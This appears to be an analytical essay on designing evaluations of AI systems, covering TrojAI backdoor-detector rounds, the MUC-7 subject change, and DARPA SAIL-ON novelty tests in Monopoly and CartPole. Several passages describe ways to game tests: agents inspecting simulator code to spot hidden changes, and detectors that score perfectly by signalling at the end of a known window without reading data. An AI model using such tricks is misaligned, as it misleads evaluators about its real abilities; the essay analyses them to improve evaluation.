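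Other clues are harder to justify. In the object-detection round of August 2022, the better detectors were right about 94% of the time on models that NIST had trained for fewer than four passes through the data, and about 75% of the time on the rest. The length of training is not itself a sign of a trojan. Reese and colleagues found similar sensitivity in many rounds and took it to mean that teams had put a lot of effort into tuning detectors to each round. These are only correlations, though, and models that need longer training may differ in other ways that matter.

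A scenario generator that reuses old recordings can let triage or robot software learn incidental details that don't carry over to new settings. A similar risk arose in February 2024, when NIST built models to sort network traffic into normal traffic and traffic from machines under an attacker's control. Each recorded packet included the addresses of the machines involved, so a model could learn which addresses belonged to infected machines, which would be useless on any other network. NIST repeated the round in March with randomised addresses so that models would not overfit to them. In this case, the suspect models might have learned the shortcut, not the teams' detectors.

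Running old systems on data from a new generator is an easy way to check whether they rely on quirks of the earlier one. When the third round opened, NIST automatically ran the new test set through every container that teams were still sharing with it. The evaluation team later tested detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on the image classifiers from all three rounds. A detector from the team ARM-UCSD did well on the third round, for which it was built, and poorly on the rounds before and after. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did better, with some of its fourth-round detectors also doing well on the second round and reasonably on the third. Comparing test and holdout scores within one round would not have revealed either result. NIST warned on its leaderboard page that the scores applied only to the dataset in question and did not measure a detector's general quality.

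An evaluator who suspects a particular habit can test for it without waiting for a new generator. In the triage example, the evaluator can shuffle the casualties in each existing scene file and run the software again. If the score drops from 80% to 55%, the software was relying on the order. Because the injuries are the same in both runs, harder scenes can't explain the drop, and even twenty scenes may be enough to expose the problem.

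## Practising on one subject and being tested on another

The organisers of MUC-7, the seventh Message Understanding Conference, changed the subject from air crashes in training and the dry run to rocket and missile launches in the formal test. Several teams published their scores on both subjects, providing a rare measurement of how much a system's score can drop when practice and test differ.

DARPA was the main funder, and the participants met in Virginia in April 1998 to discuss the results. Marsh's *TIPSTER Information Extraction Evaluation* reports 18 participating organisations, eight of them from outside the United States. In the name-finding task, a system had to mark every person, organisation, place, date, time, sum of money and percentage in news articles. In event extraction, it had to decide whether an article reported a launch and, if so, fill in a form with details such as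 the vehicle, payload, site and date. Other tasks included collecting the descriptions of each person or organisation and linking people to their employers.

### A hidden test that became practice material

The organisers started from about 158,000 articles that the New York Times News Service had put out between January and September 1996. According to Marsh and Perzanowski (1998), in *MUC-7 Evaluation of IE Technology*, they searched these for words typical of each subject and picked four sets of 100 articles, two on air crashes and two on launches. The crash sets served for training and for the dry run, which took place in September 1997. The launch sets followed in the spring:

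| Date in 1998 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2–6 March | Name-finding test on the first launch set |
| 9 March | Teams receive launch articles, instructions and answers to train for event extraction |
| 31 March | Teams receive the second launch set, the test for the remaining tasks |
| 6 April | Answers due |

The organisers took the articles for the name-finding test from the set they released for training a few days later. This saved them from labelling another hundred articles by hand, but the test had to come first, because it would not have been a surprise once developers had studied the articles.

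In the name-finding task, the subject changed but the instructions for marking names stayed the same throughout, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the data. Borthwick, Sterling and colleagues say in *NYU* that the organisers had not told participants about the new subject beforehand. Their own system, from New York University, had learned from crash reports that a word after "to" is quite often a place, presumably because planes fly to places. It had no chance to learn what usually follows "to" in articles about satellites.

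Teams doing event extraction had four weeks to adapt, by design. Marsh and Perzanowski describe the task as a test of how well a system could move to a new extraction problem in about a month. These teams used the air crash scenario to practise building an event extractor, and they expected to write new rules for whatever subject came next.

In *SRA*, Aone, Halverson and colleagues describe how SRA International's team used the four weeks. The team started with general sentence patterns and filled them with phrases from the launch articles, such as a rocket that "exploded" or the "launch of" a satellite. The training answers contained only 80 launch events, whereas the crash answers for the dry run had contained about 3,000 descriptions of people, organisations and other entities. SRA still achieved the best score in event extraction, 50.8 out of 100.

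SRA also had a component that worked out what phrases like "the company" referred to. SRA had trained it on crash articles, and it improved the descriptions of people and organisations in the crash dry run but not in the launch training articles. SRA therefore switched it off for the description task and kept it for event extraction, where it added two points in the formal test. Without launch articles to experiment on, SRA would have had good reason to leave it on for both tasks.

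### What the name-finders lost

MUC-7 scored name-finding with the *F-measure*, which combines two percentages, recall (R) and precision (P). *MUC-7 Test Scores* defines recall as the share of the names in the answer key that the system got right, and precision as the share of the system's answers that were right. With both weighted equally, F = 2PR/(P + R). If an article contains 100 names and a system marks 90, 81 of them correctly, recall is 81%, precision is 90% and F is about 85.

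The New York University group compared its own systems with others on both subjects. It entered a combination of MENE, its new statistical system, and Proteus, its older hand-written one. The score for BBN Technologies comes from the group's follow-up paper, *Exploiting Diverse Knowledge Sources via Maximum Entropy in Named Entity Recognition*.

| System | Crash articles (dry run) | Launch articles (formal test) | Drop |
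|---|---|---|---|
| IsoQuest | 96.3 | 91.6 | 4.7 |
| BBN | 95.1 | 90.4 | 4.7 |
| MENE and Proteus combined | 95.6 | 88.8 | 6.8 |
| University of Manitoba | 93.3 | 86.4 | 6.9 |
| Proteus alone | 92.2 | 86.2 | 6.0 |
| MENE alone | 92.2 | 84.2 | 8.0 |

All six systems scored five to eight points lower on launches than on crashes. The follow-up paper says the dry run had just 25 articles, although the official account gives sets of 100, so small differences between the crash scores mean little. A drop this large in every system is harder to attribute to the small sample.

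The group also retrained MENE on smaller numbers of crash articles and tested it on the dry run. With 40 articles it scored 84.1, almost exactly its score on launches after training on 350 crash articles, so training on 350 articles about the wrong subject helped about as much as training on 40 about the right one. The comparison is rough, since the launch articles may have been harder, but it suggests that even a small sample of launch articles would have helped MENE a great deal.

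BBN's score fell less than MENE's. Borthwick and colleagues suspected this was because BBN had trained on more words (790,000 to MENE's 321,000) and had chosen its sentences for variety. Miller, Crystal and colleagues report in *Algorithms That Learn to Extract Information* that BBN also used varied text to prepare for finding entities and relations, labelling about 500,000 words on both air disasters and space technology.

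Chinchor's *Overview of MUC-7/MET-2* records that the teams were disappointed with their results. Borthwick and colleagues said they were disappointed too, although their combined system came fourth of 14 entries. Chinchor was more positive about the same results because formal scores had stayed above 80, the level customers had set for practical use, even though no team had changed its system for the new subject.

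This was true of most but not all entries. Marsh and Perzanowski list 11 entries that scored above 80, the best at 93.4, and three that scored below it, at 77.7, 76.4 and 69.7. One of the entries above 80 was a run in which IsoQuest used only about a fifth of its rules to gain speed. So a customer in 1998 could probably have used a good name-finder on an unfamiliar news subject, but might not have been able to use one picked at random.

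### Why MUC-6 is a poor baseline

The best name-finding score fell from 96.4 in MUC-6, held in 1995, to 93.4 in MUC-7, and the middle of the field fell from about 93 to about 85. These drops can't be attributed to the new subject alone, because MUC-6 differed from MUC-7 in several ways besides keeping the same subject.

MUC-6 also changed the subject between practice and test for event extraction. Chinchor explains in *MUC/MET Evaluation Trends* that the dry run was about labour negotiations and the formal test was about companies replacing their managers. Teams had a month for each. Since both MUC-6 and MUC-7 changed the subject, the fall in the best event score from about 57 to about 51 doesn't show the effect of changing it. Launches, the subject of the MUC-7 test, may have been harder to extract. Marsh points out that MUC-6's events were mainly about people, while MUC-7's were more about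 objects such as rockets and satellites.

The organisers had also changed the source of the articles, from the carefully edited *Wall Street Journal* in MUC-6 to a news service that carried stories from many papers in MUC-7. IsoQuest found that the MUC-7 stories gave fewer clues to which names were organisations. The mix of answers also changed. Dates and times rose from 10% of the answers in MUC-6 to 25% in MUC-7, and places rose from 12% of the names to 32%. A system that was weak on dates would have lost points in MUC-7 even if the articles had been about company managers again.

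Other results moved in directions that the change of subject can't explain. The best score for describing people, organisations and vehicles rose from about 80 to about 87, although Aone and colleagues considered the MUC-7 version more complex. MUC-7 switched from crashes to launches in both Chinese and Japanese, but the best name-finding score in Chinese rose from about 85 in an earlier multilingual evaluation to about 91 in MUC-7, while in Japanese it fell from about 93 to about 87. Differences in systems, instructions and articles can easily outweigh an effect of five points.

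The scores on crash and launch articles are a much better guide because they come from the same systems, newspaper and instructions. But they don't measure how much of a team's success in development came from studying the practice material.

### Splitting a drop in two

When practice and test differ in kind, a drop in score can come from that difference as well as from tuning to the practice scenarios. The evaluator can separate the two causes with one more score, on fresh scenarios from the practice generator:

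total drop = (practised score − fresh score) + (fresh score − test score)

The first bracket is the loss from familiarity, and the second is the loss from the shift.

Suppose a triage team practises on collapsed buildings and the hidden test is about roadside bombs. Its software scores 0.90 on the cases it practised, 0.86 on new collapsed-building cases and 0.78 on the test. Of the total drop of 0.12, 0.04 (0.90 − 0.86) comes from familiarity with the practice cases and 0.08 (0.86 − 0.78) from the change of subject. An evaluator who had only the practice and test scores might accuse the team of overfitting, even though two-thirds of the drop came from the evaluator's own choice of subject.

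To get the middle score, the evaluator should generate a second batch of practice scenarios along with the first and keep it secret. Once the team has submitted its final system, the evaluator runs that version on the practised batch, the secret batch and the hidden test, with the same time limits and scoring. Each batch needs hundreds of scenarios, or the four-point gap could be chance. With a scenario generator this mostly takes machine time, whereas the MUC organisers would have had to label more crash articles by hand.

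The loss from the shift may occur because roadside bombings are harder than collapsed buildings for any software, because this team's software is unprepared for them, or both. To separate the two causes, the evaluator needs a version of the software prepared as well for bombings as the original was for collapsed buildings. If that version scores 0.83 on new bombing cases, then 0.03 of the 0.08 loss reflects harder cases and 0.05 reflects the lack of preparation. The evaluator can make this comparison with its own baseline system, or after the official test, when it can release bombing cases without compromising the results.

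IsoQuest came close to publishing all the scores needed for the basic split. Krupka and Hausman, in *IsoQuest, Inc.: Description of the NetOwl Extractor System as Used for MUC-7*, report these F-measures:

| Articles | September 1997 version | March 1998 version |
|---|---|---|
| Crash training set | 97.27 | 98.27 |
| Crash dry-run set | 95.35 | 96.28 |
| Launch test set | not run | 92.56 |

The launch score is higher than the official 91.60 because Krupka and Hausman corrected for an inconsistency in how the human annotators had marked some time expressions. That inconsistency in the answer key accounted for about a fifth of IsoQuest's apparent drop in score from crashes to launches.

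The March version scored 5.7 points lower on the launch test than on its training set. Its score on new crash articles is unknown, because IsoQuest had already had the dry-run articles for six months by then, but it is possible to put rough limits on it. If everything IsoQuest gained on the dry-run set after September would have carried over to new crash articles, the score would have been about 96.3, and if none of it would have, about 95.4. The shift in subject therefore accounts for between 2.8 and 3.7 points of the drop, or roughly half to two-thirds.

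Krupka and Hausman also give a hint about where that loss came from. They had added airline-related words to their system's word list, which raised the share of organisation names it found in the dry-run articles from 85% to 94%. In the launch articles, where it had no such help, it found 87%. By this measure, the launch articles were no harder to begin with, and most of the gap between 94% and 87% reflects preparation that IsoQuest had done for crashes but not for launches.

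When IsoQuest then added 42 entries from the satellite industry, such as "PanAmSat" and "Xichang", it found 93% of the organisation names in the launch articles. Of the names it marked as organisations, 95% were correct, up from 89%, partly because the new entries stopped it from marking phrases like "space shuttle". IsoQuest chose these entries after reading the test articles, so the improvement is an optimistic estimate of what practising on launch articles would have achieved. Still, adding 42 entries is a small job, and a company that knew the subject in advance could have done much of it before the test.

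### Whether to change the subject

People who buy a name-finder want to use it on next year's news, whose subjects they can't predict. A test on more air crashes would have overstated how well the MUC-7 systems would work for them, and might also have favoured the wrong system. New York University's combined system was half a point ahead of BBN's on crashes but more than a point and a half behind on launches. The half-point lead could easily be chance on so few articles, but anyone choosing between the two for general news would have more reason to care about the launch result.

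The winning system on launches, from the Language Technology Group at the University of Edinburgh, was particularly well suited to a change of subject. Mikheev, Grover and Moens explain in *Description of the LTG System Used for MUC-7* that it relied little on ready-made lists of names. It looked for phrases that strongly indicated a name's type, such as "shares of" before a company, and then used each name it found to recognise shorter versions in the same article. This method can work on companies its designers have never heard of.

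Krupka and Hausman thought the change of subject had "substantially diminished the value of the formal test". The organisers had defined name-finding as a task that did not depend on the subject, but tested it on a single subject. They thought this measured how well practising on air crashes prepared a system for satellites. Articles picked at random would have shown how well systems worked in general. The argument is a good one, even though IsoQuest had a commercial product and a disappointing score to explain.

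A test on one new subject is a single example of transfer, however many articles it contains. The Edinburgh system's errors support this. Of the 73 things it wrongly marked as places, 38 were the word "Columbia", the name of a space shuttle. About 40 of the 152 organisation names it missed were mentions of the Ariane rockets, which were counted as an organisation in the answer key. Of the 55 places it missed, 30 were planets, moons or other heavenly bodies. A test on floods or elections would have contained few of these names and might have ranked the systems differently.

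Secrecy also made the teams waste effort. IsoQuest's airline entries made sense because the company expected more airlines. It would have had little reason to write them if the organisers had announced that the subject would change, even without naming the new one. DARPA later gave teams this kind of warning in SAIL-ON, a programme on AI that has to cope with unexpected changes. A warning lets teams work on methods that transfer to a new subject, and it reveals almost nothing about the test.

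Having teams practise on one subject and testing them on another is reasonable when the evaluator wants to measure transfer and tells the teams so. If the test is meant to measure how well software does one known job, changing the subject mostly adds noise to the scores and puts teams that trusted the practice material at a disadvantage. An evaluator of triage software for bomb casualties has little reason to let teams practise only on collapsed buildings, unless it worries that they would otherwise learn the quirks of the scenario generator.

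An evaluator that wants to measure transfer should test several unfamiliar subjects and report their scores separately, so that no single subject dominates the result. It should also include new scenarios on the practised subject in the hidden test. If a team scores 0.86 on those and 0.78 on the rest, it can see that its system can do the task but does less well on unfamiliar subjects. If the team saw only the 0.78, it might spend the next year working on the wrong problem.

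## A public example generator and a secret test generator

The MUC-7 organisers changed the subject between practice and test. In DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), evaluators changed the simulated environment partway through the test. Teams built agents, programs that choose one action after another, for games and simulated control tasks. DARPA wanted agents that could detect and handle changes their developers had not foreseen, without stopping to retrain.

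Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an underwater vehicle designed for coastal waters. In a new region it might meet kelp that fouls its propellers or currents that drag it off course. If its developers had practised in that region, they could have written a rule for kelp, and a test there would show only that the rule worked.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how much such foreknowledge helps language-model agents. They altered tasks that an agent does by typing commands on a computer, changing something that a successful solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. On one set of 140 tasks, seven models solved an average of 84.1% of the originals and 53.4% of the altered versions. When the instructions mentioned the change but not how to deal with it, the models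 recovered an average of 71.7% of the loss. A practice round that revealed SAIL-ON's changes could therefore have removed much of what the test was meant to measure.

### Two generators for Monopoly

One of the programme's test beds was the board game Monopoly. Players roll two dice to move around a board of 40 spaces. They buy properties and charge rent to other players who land on them. A player who owns every property of one colour can build houses there and charge far more. The last player who is not bankrupt wins.

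Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe GNOME, the simulator they built for this test at the University of Southern California. Anyone can download the simulator, a set of standard opponents and an example generator that changes the game. The evaluators used a different, secret generator for the test.

At a public demonstration in 2020, visitors could try three kinds of change to Monopoly from the example generator. The first increased the number of dice from two to three, four or five. A player on Park Place normally has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk, two spaces ahead, in the next move. With three dice the lowest possible roll is three, so the chance is zero, and owning neighbouring properties brings in less rent. The second gave every property the same colour except for one group, which left two possible monopolies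 instead of eight. The third stretched a space over several positions. If each tax space covered five positions, a player could pay the $200 tax several times in one trip around the board.

Small differences between changes to a game can greatly affect how it plays. In Monopoly, if Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner has a complete colour group and can start building at once, but if Park Place, the only other property in its group, turns lime green too, the game plays as before.

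Practising with the example generator was shifted practice. Agents received the examples through the same interface as the test changes, so a team could check whether its agent noticed a third die and adjusted its strategy. But the team had little basis for predicting its test score, because it didn't know how the hidden changes compared with the examples.

The evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 test changes. The teams knew the three categories these fell into: new classes of object, such as a building that is neither a house nor a hotel; altered attributes, such as prices and colours; and altered representations, such as a scrambled board. With so few changes, a team that saw the whole library could have written a separate rule for each.

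### How a tournament worked

For each change, an agent played a tournament of many games. In Kejriwal and Thomas's example of a 40-game tournament, the first nine games were ordinary Monopoly and the change applied from game 10 to the end. The evaluators did not tell teams when the change would start, and they varied the starting game within a narrow range between tournaments, although a team might guess that range from practice. The agent had to signal when it was confident that the game had changed.

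The main measure was the *win ratio*, the share of games the agent won. Suppose it wins seven of the nine ordinary games (78%), 18 of the 31 changed games (58%), and eight of the last ten (80%). The change probably hurt the agent, but it seems to have recovered by the end. The evaluators therefore recorded the win ratio near the end of the tournament as well as the average after the change.

A single tournament provides little evidence. For an agent that wins 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points over 31 games and about 30 over nine. The evaluators ran several tournaments for each change. They could also vary a change within a tournament, for instance by drawing a new number of dice before every game, so an agent that had only learned to play with three dice would struggle.

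In the external evaluations that teams later published, the evaluators scored an agent's reaction by dividing its win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate, which was 65% in one evaluation. This rewards skill at ordinary Monopoly, so teams could raise their scores by practising the unchanged game, which was public. With that baseline, an agent that drops from 90% to 72% scores 72/65, or 111%, while one that wins 60% before and after the change scores 92%, even though only the first got worse.

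### Crash checks, released changes and good faith

Kejriwal and Thomas say that they typically held a "bake-in period" before the formal evaluation, in which they ran each agent to check that it did not crash. This kind of integration testing need not reveal the secret changes. But if the evaluators run only ordinary Monopoly, they will miss an agent that crashes when it meets a colour missing from its list. If they run the secret changes and send back the error message, "unknown colour: lime green" reveals one of them. Testing on public material, as in TrojAI's smoke test, avoids most of this problem, and the public example changes can trigger the same sort of crash.

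The evaluators also occasionally released small sets of changes they had used in a test. Teams could study what had gone wrong and improve their agents for the next evaluation, which used the changes that were still secret. These releases revealed much more than the bake-in period did, because each released change was real test content, and several together showed what the evaluators tended to alter and by how much.

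Releases also use up the library. If the evaluators released five changes from a library of 50 after each of three evaluations, 30% of the library would be gone. They would also have to choose the five at random or account for how they chose them when comparing scores. Releasing the changes that most agents failed would help teams most, but the remaining changes would be easier on average, so scores would rise even if no agent had improved.

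An agent runs alongside the simulator, so its developers could have it look for traces of a change in the software. For example, it might compare the names of the simulator's functions with those in the public copy and report a change before the first dice roll. The evaluators found this hard to prevent, so they relied on good faith. Kejriwal and Thomas expected teams not to look for such traces deliberately, and to use only their knowledge of the game and what a player could observe.

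The line is not always clear. An agent that reads a new rent from the data it receives each turn is doing roughly what a person does by looking at the board. In at least one later evaluation, the evaluators also knew nothing about how the agent worked. This stopped them from choosing changes to suit or trip up a particular agent, but it also meant that they could not check its design for forbidden tricks. They could instead have included dummy changes, such as renamed functions, that leave the game the same. An agent that reported a change in those tournaments would be reacting to the software, not to the game.

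### What the Monopoly evaluations found

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports how an agent from Arizona State University and Tufts University did in an external evaluation. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents, with one change partway through. Before any change, the agent won 76% of its games, and the next best team's agent won 64%. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent correctly detected the change, with no earlier false alarm, and the share of games it won afterwards.

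| Category of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | 40% detected, 71% won | 47% detected, 65% won | 48% detected, 29% won |
| Altered attribute | 90% detected, 70% won | 90% detected, 94% won | 75% detected, 62% won |
| Altered representation | 52% detected, 75% won | 32% detected, 78% won | 32% detected, 82% won |

How often the agent detected a change was only loosely related to how well it coped. It missed two-thirds of the hard representation changes and still won more games than before. It detected nearly half of the hard class changes but won only 29% of its games, against 43% for the best rival. This was the only setting in which a rival won more games than the agent.

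Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, describe a later external evaluation of an agent from the same two universities. The evaluation used more than 60 hidden changes, in the categories of actions, interactions and relations, and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent never raised a false alarm, and it detected the change in every trial except those with hard relation changes, where it detected 80%. The team attributes the misses to changes that show only after a particular move. For instance, a new rule about building on the green properties makes no difference to an agent that never owns them all. *NovPhy* (2023) found a similar difficulty in people playing physics puzzles, who generally took longer to detect changes they could not see without acting.

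The reaction scores convert to average win rates of about 89% before the changes and 88% after them, across categories and difficulties. The agent may have adapted almost perfectly, or most of the changes may have done little harm. The team's internal tests suggest some of both. In those tests, the agent won 82% to 90% of its games with its change-handling component, depending on the category, and still won 68% to 76% without it.

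Neither evaluation compared released changes with unreleased ones, so the value of GNOME's releases to the teams is unknown. The better detection in the later evaluation cannot establish that value, because the two evaluations used different categories of change.

To learn whether practice helped agents to adapt or only to recognise old changes, GNOME's evaluators could have kept the released changes in the next test and scored them separately. Suppose an agent wins 60% of its games both on five changes and on the other 45, and the evaluators then release the five. A year later, the improved agent wins 78% on the released changes and 66% on the rest. The 6-point gain on the secret changes reflects general progress, and the further 12 points on the released ones probably come from studying them. Five changes are a small sample, so the evaluators would need to repeat the comparison over several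 releases and teams.

### Practice and test changes side by side in CartPole

Washington State University (WSU) ran other SAIL-ON test beds, including VizDoom, based on the shooting game *Doom*, and a three-dimensional version of CartPole. In this version, an agent pushes a cart around a floor to keep a pole balanced on top while blocks fly about and sometimes hit it. An episode lasts up to 200 time steps, and the score is the share of those steps for which the pole stays up.

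WSU gave teams a portable generator with one "mock" change for each of eight categories, at three levels of difficulty. Teams could run the generator on their own machines and edit its code to make new changes. It could also signal to an agent that the world had changed and provide hints, ranging from the category alone to a full description such as "cart, mass, increase". A team could therefore see whether its agent failed because it had not noticed a change or because it did not know how to respond.

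WSU's *CartPole Domain* page lists both the mock changes and the changes the evaluators used in the test. This table uses the test changes from the programme's second and third phases.

| Category | Practice change | Test change |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The cart's mass changes | The pole is longer |
| Agents | Blocks cannot move | Blocks move along a line |
| Actions | Blocks start towards a random point | Blocks may start towards the cart |
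| Relations | Blocks change size | Blocks bounce off walls with more energy |
| Interactions | Blocks attract each other | Blocks attract the pole |
| Rules | Gravity acts on the blocks | Wind blows |
| Goals | The centre of the floor attracts blocks | A force pushes blocks towards the cart |
| Events | New stationary blocks appear | New moving blocks appear |

How well the practice prepared teams depended on the category. For events, an agent that counted the blocks would detect both the practice change and the test change. For goals, the two changes also have similar effects, since the cart has to stay near the centre of the floor and blocks that gather there will tend to hit it. A heavier cart is much less useful preparation for a longer pole, and larger blocks give no hint that the walls will become bouncier. An average over all eight categories would mix tests that nearly repeat the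 practice with tests that are real surprises.

*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) reports a hidden test on four of these categories. One group built the agent, and a group at a different organisation designed and ran the changes. Each trial had 200 episodes, and the first 20 to 40 were normal. The agent detected every change to the blocks themselves ("agents") or to how they acted ("actions"), but only 3% of the changes to relations and 1% of those to interactions.

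The changes were missed partly because the builders had misunderstood the names. They expected "relations" to cover changes such as a tilted floor or more friction, and "interactions" to mean contact between the blocks and the cart. The missed changes also had little effect on the task, which left the agent little to notice. It kept the pole up 87% of the time with altered relations and 90% of the time with altered interactions.

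Perfect detection did not guarantee a good response either. When blocks targeted the cart, the agent kept the pole up 47% of the time, about the same as a baseline agent (48%) that did not try to detect changes. The agent had no way to dodge blocks that moved faster than it could.

### Whether anyone had foreseen the changes

The evaluators hid the individual changes well, but they had told teams what kinds to expect. Langley reports that DARPA's 2019 presentation to prospective teams named nine kinds of change, including changes to object classes, attributes, goals and context. So a test change that Kejriwal and Thomas call "unanticipated" could still belong to a category that teams knew about.

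Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not know which changes the test would include, but they designed their agent to track rents, the number of properties in a colour group, the number of dice and of sides on each die, and how often each side came up. These cover much of what someone might alter in Monopoly. The agent detected 75% to 90% of the attribute changes, which it was built to look for, and at most 52% of the others. Part of this gap may be because attributes are easier to observe, since the best rival scores on easy and medium attribute changes were also high.

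Boult and colleagues openly describe their approach as "explicitly anticipating particular classes of novelty". They consider this compatible with the idea of novelty, and there is a good case for that. An engineer who knows that parts wear out will monitor them without knowing which one will fail first. A vehicle that can handle any unexpected current is useful even if its designers always knew that currents vary. But its success with currents is weak evidence that it could handle an attack by a predator.

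The CartPole team's mistakes also show that teams can learn less from a category name than they might expect. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, point out that SAIL-ON's researchers had defined the categories only informally, and offer formal tests for eight of them. They distinguish changes to how a world works, such as a new rule about rent, from changes to the scenario generator, such as giving players more money at the start. Clearer definitions would have saved Boult's group from guessing, and would also have made it easier for teams to prepare for every kind of change on the list.

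Molineaux and colleagues also object that experts usually build the changes by hand for one particular environment. Their alternative is a program that takes a formal description of any environment and alters its objects, actions and rules. Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, used this program on Monopoly and VizDoom to rely less on human imagination. The program produces a hundred or more candidate changes. A developer picks one, writes it into the simulator, and tests whether it raises or lowers a baseline agent's win rate. Once the description of the game exists, each change takes two to four hours.

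Some of the results are unlike anything in GNOME's demonstration. In one version of Monopoly, players can move only when their dice match. In another, players owe rent only when the property's owner is in jail, and the baseline agent's win rate falls from 69% to almost zero. In VizDoom, six changes reduced a baseline agent's win rate from 99.1% to between 0% and 52.6%. One of them turned the player a further 15 degrees to the left after every turn.

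A person still chooses among the candidates and can pick the ones that seem sensible or familiar. The check against a baseline agent is also ambiguous, because a large drop in the agent's performance may mean that it failed to adapt or that no strategy works any more. Singh and colleagues address this by keeping a change only if the original solution fails and a revised one succeeds. This filter is better for a test of adaptation, but it excludes any change that the model they use to check solutions cannot handle.

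Singh and colleagues also tested how practising on changes from the same generator as the test affects an agent. They trained one copy of a small language model on 8,000 unaltered tasks, and another with half of those tasks replaced by altered ones. On new tasks altered by the same tool, the first copy scored 11.1% and the second 27.6%, while both scored about 56% on unaltered tasks. The gain was much smaller on a harder set of tasks, from 2.7% to 4.1%, perhaps because the model could do few of them in any case.

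The same tool made the changes in both test sets, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that tool, as some TrojAI detectors did, instead of learning to adapt in general. GNOME's evaluators would have had the same uncertainty if they had published their test generator. Keeping it secret let them at least tell that an agent was handling changes its developers had not practised on.

To support the stronger claim that an agent can handle a kind of change nobody expected, the evaluators would have needed to keep a whole category off the published list. They could have told teams that such a category existed without describing it, so nobody assumed the list was complete. An agent that won 85% of its games on the listed categories and 50% on the unlisted one would probably owe much of its success to preparation. The evaluators would also have needed to check that the unlisted changes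 weren't inherently harder, for example by telling the agent about each one and seeing whether its win rate recovered.

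## What teams can infer about test settings from practice scenarios

GNOME's evaluators kept their test generator secret, so teams could only guess what it produced. Teams get much better evidence when an evaluator also uses the test generator to make practice scenarios. Even if none of those scenarios appear in the test, a team can count, sort and measure them to work out many of the generator's settings.

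### What twenty scenarios reveal

With same-generator practice, simple probability shows how much a team can expect to learn. Take a type of scenario that makes up a share p of the generator's output, such as scenes with a burned casualty. Each scenario has a probability of 1 − p of being some other type. If the scenarios are independent, all n of them are other types with probability (1 − p)^n, so the team sees the type at least once with probability

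1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 20, this is 64%. For a 95% chance the team would need 59 scenarios.

Seeing no burns in 20 practice scenarios is weak evidence that the test has none. Even if 14% of the generator's scenarios had burns, about 5% of practice sets of that size would contain none.

The same formula applies to templates. If a generator picks at random from 30 equally likely templates, 20 practice scenarios will cover about 15 of them (49%) on average, because some templates come up more than once. About half the test scenarios will then come from templates the team has already seen. If its software succeeds on 95% of those and 75% of the rest, it will score about 85% overall, and the team won't be able to see the difference from that total alone.

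A team that doesn't know there are 30 templates can still estimate the chance that the next scenario will use one it hasn't seen. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out that this chance is approximately the share of observations that belong to kinds seen only once. In this example, 10 or 11 of the 20 scenarios will typically use a template that none of the others use, so the team would estimate the chance at about 53%. The true figure is about 51%.

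Teams can learn ranges faster. Suppose the generator draws a setting uniformly from a continuous range of width R. The n values a team observes divide the range into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the smallest and largest values lie on average R/(n + 1) inside the ends. In the triage example, the helicopter lands between minute 10 and minute 15. Among 20 practice scenes, the earliest landing will on average come 14 seconds after minute 10, and the latest 14 seconds before minute 15. The team can correct for this small gap by dividing the distance between its smallest and largest values by n − 1 and extending the observed range by the result at each end.

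The range of a setting is even easier to infer when its values are whole numbers. If every number of casualties from three to eight is equally likely, a set of 20 scenes will include at least one with three casualties and one with eight about 95% of the time.

| Practice scenarios | Chance of seeing a 5% type | Share of 30 templates seen | Average gap at each end of a five-minute range |
|---|---|---|---|
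| 5 | 23% | 16% | 50 seconds |
| 20 | 64% | 49% | 14 seconds |
| 60 | 95% | 87% | 5 seconds |
| 240 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 second |

With more practice scenarios, a team's estimate of a setting's range improves faster than its estimate of its own score. Going from 5 to 20 scenarios halves the margin of error on the practice score, but it cuts the average gap between the most extreme value seen and each true limit by more than two-thirds. This assumes that the generator draws values uniformly. If it rarely produced values near the limits, teams would have more trouble finding them but would also lose less by getting them wrong.

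### Guessing when the world changes

Some tests measure whether software notices a change in its surroundings. In these tests, a good estimate of when the change may occur can substitute for the ability to notice it. For example, in an hour-long triage test, a faulty sensor might start to under-report every pulse at a random moment between minute 20 and minute 30, and the software has to signal when it notices. As in the Monopoly evaluations, a signal counts as correct if it comes after the change and there was no earlier false alarm.

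After 20 practice runs, a team can search its logs for the moment when each fault began, which is much easier than noticing it live. On average, the earliest fault will start about 29 seconds after minute 20 and the latest about 29 seconds before minute 30. With the correction above, the team can estimate that faults start between about minute 20 and minute 30. It can then write software that signals a fault at minute 30 in every run. This software would get a perfect detection score without using any pulse data, with an average delay of five minutes. A detector that analyses the pulses and catches 85% of faults would rank below it unless the scoring penalised delay heavily.

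A team can also gain from the window without cheating so openly. Suppose its detector reads the pulses but has a 1% chance of a false alarm each minute. It will raise a false alarm before the fault in about 22% of runs. If the team switches the detector off until minute 20, that share falls to about 5%, although the detector is no better at recognising a faulty sensor.

Teams in the Monopoly tournaments could in principle have used the same trick, since Kejriwal and Thomas varied the starting game only within a narrow range. No published result shows that a team did so.

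Public datasets for anomaly detection have a similar weakness. In these tests, a program reads a series of measurements, such as those from a server or a spacecraft, and marks the abnormal part. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, list "run-to-failure bias" among four common flaws. As *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) explains, anomalies in the affected datasets tend to come at the end, so a program can improve its score by guessing that the last time steps are abnormal. The same survey partly defends this pattern because real machines usually do run normally before they fail. Even so, a program that always marks the latest reading as abnormal would not help a plant operator.

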